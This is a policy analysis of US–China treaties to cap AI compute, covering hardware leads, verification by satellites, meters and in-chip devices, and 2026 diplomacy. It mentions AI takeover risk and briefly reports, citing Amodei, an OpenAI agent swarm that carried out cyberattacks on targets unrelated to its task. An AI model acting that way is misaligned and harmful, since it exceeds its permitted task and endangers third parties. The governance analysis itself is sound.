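The trade rules have a similar effect. Sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, but sales of the machines that make them need the whole Council's consent, so Washington could block them. The draft treats the two differently because chips last only a few years, while a state could join, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave. China could buy enough American chips to match the United States during the agreement, but it would remain less able to make them.

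### AI 2040's Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move almost all of them into data centres that both countries can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

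The plan assumes that a government might hide the other 1.5% of chips and use them to train military AI. According to the essay, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The hidden chips would also fall further behind each year, because the government could not easily replace them with newer ones while both countries controlled production.

Plan A sets a ceiling on the capability of AI models, and both countries raise it at the same time and rate. The plan does not freeze compute. In the scenario, compute grows enormously, and the US government pays citizens a dividend pegged to it. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as production increases. The plan also tries to get most improvements in AI from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, which could leak to a hidden project.

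This reliance on compute makes hardware more important for reaching each new ceiling. But a leader that reached a ceiling first would have to wait there, so it would use its extra compute to run more copies of a model rather than a better one. Those copies could still shift the balance of power. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have pulled ahead by a factor of nine, enough to "easily crush its rival".

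The plan would confine this kind of growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. In the scenario, the two countries also rebalance their shares of things like robots. Monitoring would show China that it was falling behind, but only the rebalancing would address the gap.

Alexander says the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because treaties tend to break down, a hidden project would eventually succeed, and improving chips and algorithms might one day let a university's computers train a dangerous model. After that, no government could be confident that its rival was complying. Alexander thinks that stopping technical progress entirely could require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown, and so prefers a deadline. The MIRI draft might have to last for decades, which is too long to simply wait out improvements in hardware.

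Plan A also deliberately keeps each side able to destroy the other's data centres, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A state that tried to use its compute lead to dominate its rival could lose that compute first. In the bargaining condition, this limits the leader's chance of winning a race, however efficient its chips become.

Mutual vulnerability also responds to a worry that *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* attributes to Tom Davidson. If a large stock of chips accumulated under a deal, any race that followed would start with far more compute than a race today would. But mutual vulnerability is itself dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, notes that it could allow any one of a few governments to cause a worldwide loss of compute, though he still considers this better than letting those governments cut off only the people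 they dislike.

A hardware lead could eventually weaken this deterrent. If efficiency improves by 40% a year for ten years, a 35-megawatt site could then do the work that needs a gigawatt today. Smaller sites are easier to hide or put underground, and the leading state could build them first.

### A cap on the share of compute used for research

The compute reallocation plan of November 2026 applies to AI companies, and Dean and Larsen want it to start in January 2027. Each company could use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research. That research includes running experiments, preparing data, training more capable models, and using AI internally to support this work. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers.

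Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They think this delay most likely isn't enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to put in place something like Plan A or MIRI's halt.

Dean and Larsen would have each company calculate its research share by logging the hours each type of chip spends on each task and converting them into hours on a standard chip.

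Suppose a company owns 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that are three times as fast, which together provide as much compute as 400,000 old chips. If chips were counted without weighting for speed, the company could assign 30,000 new chips to research, which is 15% of its chips but 22.5% of its compute. If each new chip were counted as two old ones instead of three, it could assign 22,500 new chips, or 16.9% of its actual compute. The wrong conversion ratio causes only a limited error here because it distorts both the compute used for research and the total.

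A cap on the share of compute used for research doesn't reduce a lead between states. If one state has three times as much compute as another, 15% of its compute is also three times as much. The cap also allows more research compute as total compute grows. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.3. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, a company would regain its earlier amount of research compute within about a year and a half. If a power cap limited growth to 40% a year, this would take more than four years.

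### Comparing the remedies

The remedies in these drafts, and others that negotiators could borrow from earlier treaties, have very different effects on a hardware lead. The table compares them in an example where each state may use one gigawatt unless the remedy changes that limit. The leader's chips start three times as efficient as the laggard's and improve by 40% a year, while the laggard's improve by 20%. The third column shows how much more compute the leader would get from each new gigawatt if the agreement ended after five years.

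| Remedy | Leader's compute relative to the laggard's after 5 years | Leader's advantage per new gigawatt after breakout | Most likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal power cap) | 6.5 | 6.5 | China |
| Equal performance cap | 1 | 6.5 | United States |
| Power cap that shrinks by 29% a year for both | 6.5 | 6.5 | China |
| Power cap that shrinks for the leader only, to cancel its lead | 1 | 6.5 | United States |
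| Fixed 2:1 ratio in H100-equivalents | 2 | 6.5 | China |
| Complete freeze on better chips | 3 | 3 | Chip companies and China |
| Leader's newest chips for half of the laggard's power | 1.7 | 6.5 | Parts of both governments |
| 15% cap on the share used for research | 6.5 | 6.5 | AI companies |

The freeze is the hardest remedy to enforce, but it is the only one that reduces the leader's advantage after a breakout, because the others do not affect the leader's factories and designs.

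### Counting performance

A cap in H100-equivalents allows the same amount of compute however much chips improve, so it removes the leader's edge in installed compute for as long as both states comply. The United States would give up the most, because it would lose most of its advantage in the number of chips as well as the benefit of better ones. Since better chips would only save electricity under the cap, American companies would have less reason to pay for new designs, which might slow the growth of the country's efficiency lead.

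*Introducing Plan A* argues that an enforced tie would favour China over the United States because China is currently losing the race. The United States might accept a tie only if it feared the race more than it valued its lead.

The best technical objection to measuring compute in H100-equivalents is that they leave out memory and the connections between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both in a single index, but the two states would have to agree on the workload it is based on.

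The MIRI draft suggests another solution. Its limit on small clusters applies to speed or memory, whichever a cluster reaches first. A national cap could work the same way, so that a state could not get around it by improving only one of the two. But this might not treat both states equally. Huawei's CloudMatrix has more memory relative to its speed than Nvidia's comparable system, so a memory limit could stop China from using all the FLOP/s it was allowed.

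### Limits that tighten over time

If a power cap shrank by 29% a year for both states, the leader, whose chips improve by 40% a year, would keep its compute constant. The laggard, whose chips improve by only 20% a year, would lose more than half of its compute in five years. An equal schedule would stop total compute from growing by cutting the laggard's compute, so China, as the laggard, would have good reason to refuse it.

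A schedule could instead apply only to the leader. In the example, the United States would start with a third of China's power allowance, and the US allowance would fall by 14% a year to keep the two states level. American negotiators would find it hard to defend a treaty that gave China three times as much electricity at the start and more than six times as much after five years, even if the computing power were equal.

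Chips improve in jumps, so under either schedule a fixed yearly cut would be too harsh at some times and too weak at others. The parties could tie the limit to measured efficiency, but the leader would then benefit from making its chips look less efficient than they are.

Better algorithms create a much larger problem for a tightening schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep up, the limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. The threshold for banned training runs would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years, which is below the level at which the draft now starts requiring approval. This is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on algorithms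 instead of relying only on lower limits.

The draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the training thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. A change that removed the leader's advantage might therefore last only a month.

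If the treaty itself set a schedule, the limit would instead tighten automatically, and the leader would need the laggard's consent to stop it. That makes an automatic schedule more credible than a power to revise, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. The parties could reduce this risk by letting the technical body adjust the size of each cut within a narrow range.

### Fixed ratios between states

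A treaty could allow the United States some multiple of China's H100-equivalents, much as the Washington treaty allowed Japan 60% of American battleship tonnage. This would limit the American lead without removing it. At a ratio of 2:1, China would know how far behind it would be in ten years, which it could not know under any power cap.

The two countries would find it hard to agree on a ratio. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* relays arguments that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that enshrined American superiority, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no ratio would satisfy both countries. The essay concedes that a deal may then be impossible unless the United States gets a lot in return, but notes that many past agreements looked impossible until the pressure for them became strong enough. Even if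 they reached a deal, an unequal ratio could become a domestic grievance, as it did in Japan.

A compute ratio that changes over time might look like a good compromise. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and a treaty could lower that ratio by 18% a year until the two countries were equal after ten years. The United States would keep its lead at first, and the Chinese government could promise its public eventual equality.

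Bargaining theory suggests that this is the wrong order. The leader would be more tempted to leave as its chips improved and its share under the treaty fell. The temptation would be greatest near the end, just when China was supposed to receive the main benefit.

Negotiators could also balance a concession in one area against an advantage in another, as the Washington treaty did with tonnage and Pacific bases. An AI treaty could set equal performance caps while leaving the United States and its allies in control of the best chipmaking machines. China could then defend the treaty as equal, and the United States would keep its advantage in a breakout, though that advantage would still leave the treaty vulnerable.

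### Restricting chip research and factories

If a freeze on chip research worked perfectly, a threefold lead would still be threefold when the agreement ended. But everyone who ran AI would go on paying for electricity that better chips could have saved, and chip companies would lose most of their reason to develop new products. China might also refuse to agree to a freeze, because it would stop China from catching up.

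The freeze could be more acceptable to China if it let the trailing state improve its chips until they matched the leader's at the time of signing, with neither state allowed to go further. If its chips improved by 20% a year, China would close a threefold gap in about six years. It would then be the United States whose position weakened, but gradually and to a limit both sides knew in advance.

Enforcement is harder for chips than for algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while the relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. They suggest that monitoring chipmakers would be cheaper than tracking all these people.

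Even then, progress could continue through products that the agreement doesn't restrict. Phone chips and AI chips are made with similar processes, and TSMC would presumably keep making transistors smaller for phones. However, AI chips are easy to recognise, at least for now, by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could therefore let a factory use a new process for phone chips but not for AI chips. This would limit the efficiency of the AI chips in use, but the new process would be ready for AI chips after a breakout.

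A stronger measure would be to close chip factories. MIRI's authors estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A lead in chip design would help little for most of that time, because nobody could make the chips. But the engineers would keep their knowledge, so the leading state would probably rebuild faster. MIRI's authors decided against this option because they think monitoring can work and decommissioning would cause the world to lose the benefits of existing AI.

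A limit on yearly output is cheaper but weaker, because a state with idle factories could raise production soon after leaving the agreement.

### Selling or sharing chips

The leader could reduce the gap by selling its best chips to the laggard, which the MIRI draft would usually allow. In the example, if China ran half of its gigawatt on the newest American chips after five years, the American lead would be 1.7-fold instead of 6.5-fold. If China used only those chips, the lead would disappear.

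But the sales would have to continue. If China filled its data centres with today's best American chips and never received newer ones, the United States would have a 5.4-fold lead after five years. That is not much smaller than the 6.5-fold lead it would have if China relied on its own new chips.

A more cautious policy is to sell China only chips about as good as those it can make itself. Under a performance cap, such sales would let China fill its allowance sooner. Under a power cap, they would barely help China, because the chips would do no more work per watt than Chinese ones. They would still bring American companies revenue and take customers from Huawei. This would be the worst combination for China, because its own industry would lose business while the efficiency gap stayed the same.

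American opponents would object that better chips could help China in a race, but the chips would age within a few years and the United States could stop supplying new ones. The MIRI draft also lists remote deactivation as one possible safeguard. But the Executive Council would control deactivation and decide by consensus, so China could presumably block it for its own chips. If the United States alone controlled deactivation, China would have good reason not to buy the chips.

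China has been reluctant to depend on American chips even without such a switch. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that Beijing wants 80% of the chips in this network to be domestic. If American chips used the remaining fifth of the power, today's lead would shrink from threefold to about 2.1-fold, and the lead after five years would shrink from 6.5-fold to 3.1-fold. James adds that limited domestic production could delay the plan's 2028 timeline, which might make Beijing more willing to import for a while.

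Governments could share the results of computation instead of the chips. In Plan A, the AI models that companies train under the ceiling are available to everyone. Sharing models would remove most of the gap in model quality without giving China any hardware it could use after a breakout. The United States could still run more copies, and China would have to trust that its access would continue.

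### Limits on use

Limits on use restrict what each state may do with its chips, but not the chips themselves. A cap on the share of compute used for research preserves the leader's edge, but a cap set at a fixed amount would not. Suppose each state could devote 500,000 H100-equivalents to capabilities research, and the leader had 6.5 million in total while the laggard had one million. Both would have the same amount of compute for research, and the leader could use its other six million to serve customers. A fixed cap might appeal to Washington more than a limit on chip performance, because American companies would still profit from better chips.

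AI companies would probably resist, since research helps them stay ahead of their competitors. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object to inspectors checking what their chips were doing. To accommodate them, the MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though it warns that parties might see different rules for different sites as unfair.

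*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of slowing AI research needs verified reports of how companies use their compute. Even a rule that delays the use of a new model inside a company fails if the company can run that model on chips nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%.

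The most serious objection is that a state could change how it uses its chips much faster than it could build new ones. In the example, the leader could leave the agreement and move six million H100-equivalents from serving customers to research in days or weeks, while the laggard could add only half a million. The leader would go from equality in research compute to a 6.5-fold advantage.

Technical restrictions could slow a state that tries to move chips from serving customers to research. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. The MIRI draft would let inspectors require slow connections in data centres that only serve models, so a state would have to rewire those data centres before training in them. But research increasingly includes work that looks like ordinary use. Dean and Larsen, for example, count the practice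 answers that a model produces in reinforcement learning as inference. Slow connections would do much less to stop a state from moving this work onto chips that had been serving customers.

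## Whether inspectors could measure a lead

A performance cap limits a state's total compute, calculated by multiplying the number of chips of each type by an agreed speed for that type. If the agreed speeds are half the true ones, the state can own twice the compute the treaty intended. A power cap that tightens as chips improve also needs a figure for computation per watt. Inspectors would have to establish these numbers for hardware that both states consider commercially and militarily sensitive.

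Engineers have proposed many ways to do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that those a treaty most needs tend to be the least mature. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, not a survey of experts. The table uses them where they exist.

| Method | What it measures | Would it reveal an unannounced improvement in chips? | Maturity | What the other side learns |
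|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, cooling equipment and likely power of large sites | No | In use | Little beyond location |
| Power meters | Electricity drawn | No | Deployable for rough estimates | When a site is busy |
| Factory and supply-chain records | Number and type of chips | Yes, once a new type enters production | Registries are near-term | Output, customers and production problems |
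| On-site inspection with benchmark tests | Speed and power of installed chips | Yes, at declared sites | Inspection is deployable, but no agreed test exists | Real performance of the hardware |
| Devices built into chips | Work the chips actually do | Yes, for chips that carry the device | Needs research and development | Little, if the chip does the checking itself |

### Satellites and power meters

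Satellites can observe a state without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find them reliable for detecting sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster a hundredth of that size fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used open sources, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

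Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building. If analysts estimate that a site draws 100 megawatts, it could hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents if it is as efficient as Huawei's Horinger data centre, or 150,000 if it is as efficient as Colossus 2. Analysts can't tell which is the case unless they already know how efficient the chips are.

A meter on the power line measures electricity more exactly, but it still cannot show how much computing the chips do with that electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on Nvidia A100s. It depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, and a meter outside the chip detects none of these. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out undeclared work exceeding the machine's full capacity in its declared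 format. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under tight restrictions, the uncertainty fell to about 6% of the machine's capacity. Meters are therefore a useful cross-check once inspectors know which chips are in use, but they cannot show how efficient those chips are. Under a power cap, a state would probably use its whole allowance both before and after an upgrade, so the reading would not change.

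Meters are better at finding undeclared sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Data from the US grid could often reveal hidden loads of that size. But detection this way assumes that investigators can trust the measurements, as a government can on its own grid. Foreign inspectors would depend on data from the inspected state's utilities, and detailed records would also reveal how busy its factories and military sites were.

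### How rising efficiency shrinks the target

Satellites and meters detect buildings and electricity use. As chips become more efficient, each site that inspectors miss can do more computing, so these methods offer less protection even if they still find the same share of sites. A site just under 10 megawatts can hold about 10,000 H100s. After five years of improvement at 40% a year, chips would be 5.4 times as efficient, and the same site could hold the equivalent of 54,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days on the first cluster and 54 on the second.

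This process has already begun. Parshall puts an H100 server at 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and a newer GB200 server at 0.66.

Inspectors could partly make up for this with more visits. In Parshall's example, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 131 small sites, among about 235,000 possible locations in the United States. About 2,600 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites within two years, if inspectors never overlooked a cluster they visited. If each site did 5.4 times as much computation with the same electricity, the run would need only 25 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 13,000 visits a year. That would be a large programme, but smaller than that of the US workplace safety agency, which carries out roughly 30,000 inspections a year.

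Better algorithms reduce the electricity needed for a dangerous training run much faster than better chips do. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest of these rates, combined with a 40% yearly gain in hardware efficiency, the electricity needed would fall about 1,300-fold in five years, with algorithms contributing a factor of 243 and chips a factor of 5.4. If a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable, however well inspectors measured hardware.

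More efficient chips help a hidden site only if it can get them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and monitoring known sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training runs get smaller, while tracking new chips should stay feasible. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a hidden cluster could not replace its old chips and would need as much electricity as before.

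### Counting chips at the factory

Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction would need engineering but no fundamental research, so the paper rates it as near-term.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained number to around a million. Location is harder to establish than ownership. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

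A million missing chips would be about 5% of the total, but their type could matter more than their number, since Nvidia's best chips are several times as fast as Huawei's. Factory records would help inspectors identify the type, because a new design has to go through fabrication, testing and packaging before it reaches a data centre. Inspectors at those stages would learn of an unannounced chip before its owner could use it in large numbers, but they would miss software improvements, which can raise the utilisation of the same hardware.

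American inspectors could see from SMIC's factory records how many usable chips it gets from each wafer, and Washington would learn from this how well its export controls were working. Chinese inspectors could learn from TSMC's records which customers were ordering what, and when the next generation would arrive.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a cap on a state's total data-centre compute would need only effective supply-chain tracking, with no special hardware in the chips. A performance cap would therefore need fewer untested technologies than a rule on how states use their chips. However, tracking gives only the number of chips of each type, so inspectors would need another source for the speed of each type.

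### Testing the chips

Inspectors could measure a lead most directly by running the same programs on both states' chips and recording the speed and the electricity used. They could test arithmetic, memory and networking separately, which would show improvements that do not appear in a single FLOP/s figure. They would also find a new type of chip if its owner had installed it at a declared site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have states accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their chips, and let inspectors re-run declared work to check that the declarations are accurate. It is uncertain whether states would use such powers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention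 lets members demand challenge inspections, but that none has ever taken place.

Benchmarking a chip reveals less than inspecting a site's actual work, because inspectors can run their own programs without seeing the owner's models or data. It would still give a rival accurate figures for the chip's performance, and inspectors inside the building might learn other secrets. The same trade-off between verification and secrecy makes states wary of arms inspections in general.

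Engineers could check a benchmark result by taking the chip apart, as analysts did with Huawei's Ascend 910C, and judging whether its size, transistor density and memory fit its declared speed. A teardown would expose much more of the design than a benchmark does, so the leading state would have good reason to refuse one for its newest chips.

### Meters inside the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would place a small measuring device, the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and the outside world, with a tamper-proof enclosure around both. The guarantee processor follows the data and instructions that pass in and out, checks them against an agreed rule and signs a statement of the result with a secret key. The devices in a data centre can combine their statements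 into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact number. If someone interferes with the enclosure, the device erases its key and can also disable the chip permanently.

Inspectors could measure a lead using a device that counts a chip's operations. A faster chip would register more operations as soon as it began work, whether or not its owner had announced it. Inspectors could divide that count by the site's metered electricity to get the site's efficiency in practice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that such a device could also read the chip's memory, network traffic and power use, which might reveal improvements that the count misses. But inspectors would get no data from a new chip without the device, so they would still have to track chip production.

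Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. It says purpose-built meters and flexHEGs need research and development. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

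Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the devices to all leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the devices would cover frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034, well into a ten-year agreement. A treaty that slowed chip production would lengthen the wait because states would keep their old chips longer. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

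The main attraction of flexHEGs is that they expose little information. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that states might reject chips that send details of their activity to a regulator or a rival, but could accept chips that check the rules locally and report only the result. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else, can in principle offer similar privacy without a special device, but they are far too slow for now. In a comparison from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a model running normally produced 668 tokens a second. With such a proof, it ran about 500,000 times slower, or about 12 minutes per token.

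### Trusting a rival's chips

A lagging state can check some of the leader's claims. China has many Nvidia chips, bought or smuggled, and its engineers can measure them. They cannot measure a chip generation that never reaches China, and no Chinese factory makes anything similar enough to show them what to expect. Under a performance cap, the leader would also have a reason to understate its chips' performance. A laggard could therefore reasonably doubt even an honest declaration.

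The same doubt applies to measuring devices inside the leader's chips. As Aarne and Petrie note, people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. Given that suspicion, the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American guarantee processor on trust, and the US government would be just as unlikely to accept a Chinese one.

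Aarne and Petrie offer three solutions. The states could review an existing design together, develop a new one jointly and justify each choice to the other side, or use two processors, one from each side. The device could then lock whenever the processors' outputs differed, so neither state would need to trust the other's component. They suggest this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which a rich state could easily afford.

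Someone would also have to check that factories build the agreed design. If testers examine a random share p of all devices, their chance of picking at least one of n compromised devices is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in every 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and testing three in every 1,000 gives a 95% chance. Checking declared performance takes far fewer tests. If 1% of a state's million declared chips were secretly a faster type, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

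Joint testing could work in the same way. Inspectors from both states would pick chips at random from each other's declared stocks, run an agreed set of programs and measure power use with instruments that both sides had examined. The chips could stay in their owner's country. The lagging state would get a rating that did not rely on the leader's own claims, and the leader would reveal its chips' performance without revealing how they work.

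These tests could not prove that the leader had no better chip in a laboratory, and suspicion alone can make a laggard leave an agreement. But a prototype adds almost no compute until a factory mass-produces it, and inspectors at the factory would notice that. Joint testing and factory monitoring could therefore give the laggard some warning, though it still could not be certain how fast the leader could build after a breakout.

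Little of this work has begun. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), no technology for verifying how states use AI chips is mature, and barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign compute in case a deal comes before the technology is ready. It also proposes a competition in which teams, possibly including national AI institutes, run clusters of less than a megawatt under mock agreements and win prizes for exposing each other's violations. A first attempt to measure a lead could use older Nvidia chips, which the US and China both already own.

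## What governments have said and done about unequal limits

Inspectors could probably measure a hardware lead well enough to enforce a cap on AI compute, but the United States and China would first have to want a cap. In 2026 the two countries resumed official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. In public, American officials mostly talked about staying ahead, while commentators close to the Chinese government warned about China being held back.

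### The American case for keeping a lead

During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent also said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead, and doubted that the two countries would be having the same talks if China were ahead. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website.

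On Bessent's view, the United States would lose its bargaining power if it accepted a limit that ended its lead. An equal power cap would cut its sevenfold advantage in compute to about threefold, and an equal performance cap would eliminate it. His argument therefore counts against both caps, but more strongly against the performance cap.

The argument can also support making a deal soon. If China negotiates because it is behind, the United States can ask for the most while its lead is large. But if Washington refuses to trade that lead for anything, China may come to talks that produce no limits.

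### The September calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales a slowdown might affect, had dissented two days earlier. Parekh summarises the US and Chinese governments' response as "Washington and Beijing pass".

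Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of pace. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets that had nothing to do with its task. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
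2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step offers a way to verify what American companies do. It would not cover Chinese laboratories unless China also let evaluators in, so verification is much further along for the steps that do not involve China.

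Amodei also argues in the essay that, without China, democracies should slow down by no more than the lead American companies have over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed by more, he warns, those projects could pull ahead and would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

This rule allows little extra time. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated the American lead over China at about eight months. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Americans would use up that lead in 16 months and gain eight extra months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gaining that much time would require either a larger lead or Chinese participation.

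Under an equal power cap, today's threefold US lead in hardware efficiency could keep China roughly 13 to 18 months behind. American companies could then slow down by about a year without losing first place. China's lag would also make the cap unattractive to China.

### Coordinating on safety while withholding chips

In November, Amodei restated the third step more specifically in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Most of the new proposals concerned American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

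By December, Amodei was slightly more open to a joint halt. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred a set of measures that again included chip export controls, along with limits on distillation.

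In the bargaining models, a growing hardware lead gives the state that is behind a reason to refuse a deal. Amodei's plan depends on that lead because it allows American companies to slow down safely. The plan might work if the only aim is to pace American companies. But it is a weak offer to China, which would have to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting the chips and model outputs that China uses to catch up.

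Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a lead in AI models would become military dominance. A country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and China is strong in several of these. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Fearon describes the same danger in a declining state.

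### What Trump rejected

On 29 September President Trump met technology executives at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises his terms to them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

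This happened about a week after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the same subject. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control.

Trump and Xi repeated these positions on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up little by taking Xi's position, because the state that is behind loses less from endorsing restraint in general, and Xi's call for human control did not commit China to limiting its own compute.

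### What the Trump–Xi meetings settled

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and three times in 2026. The results of the September meeting fit Campbell's (2026) forecast in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that the leaders were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI but might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides announced or discussed on AI | What it means for compute |
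|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Plans for a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors | No limit on either state |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | No limit, but a place to discuss one |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | No limit, and the dispute over chips continued |

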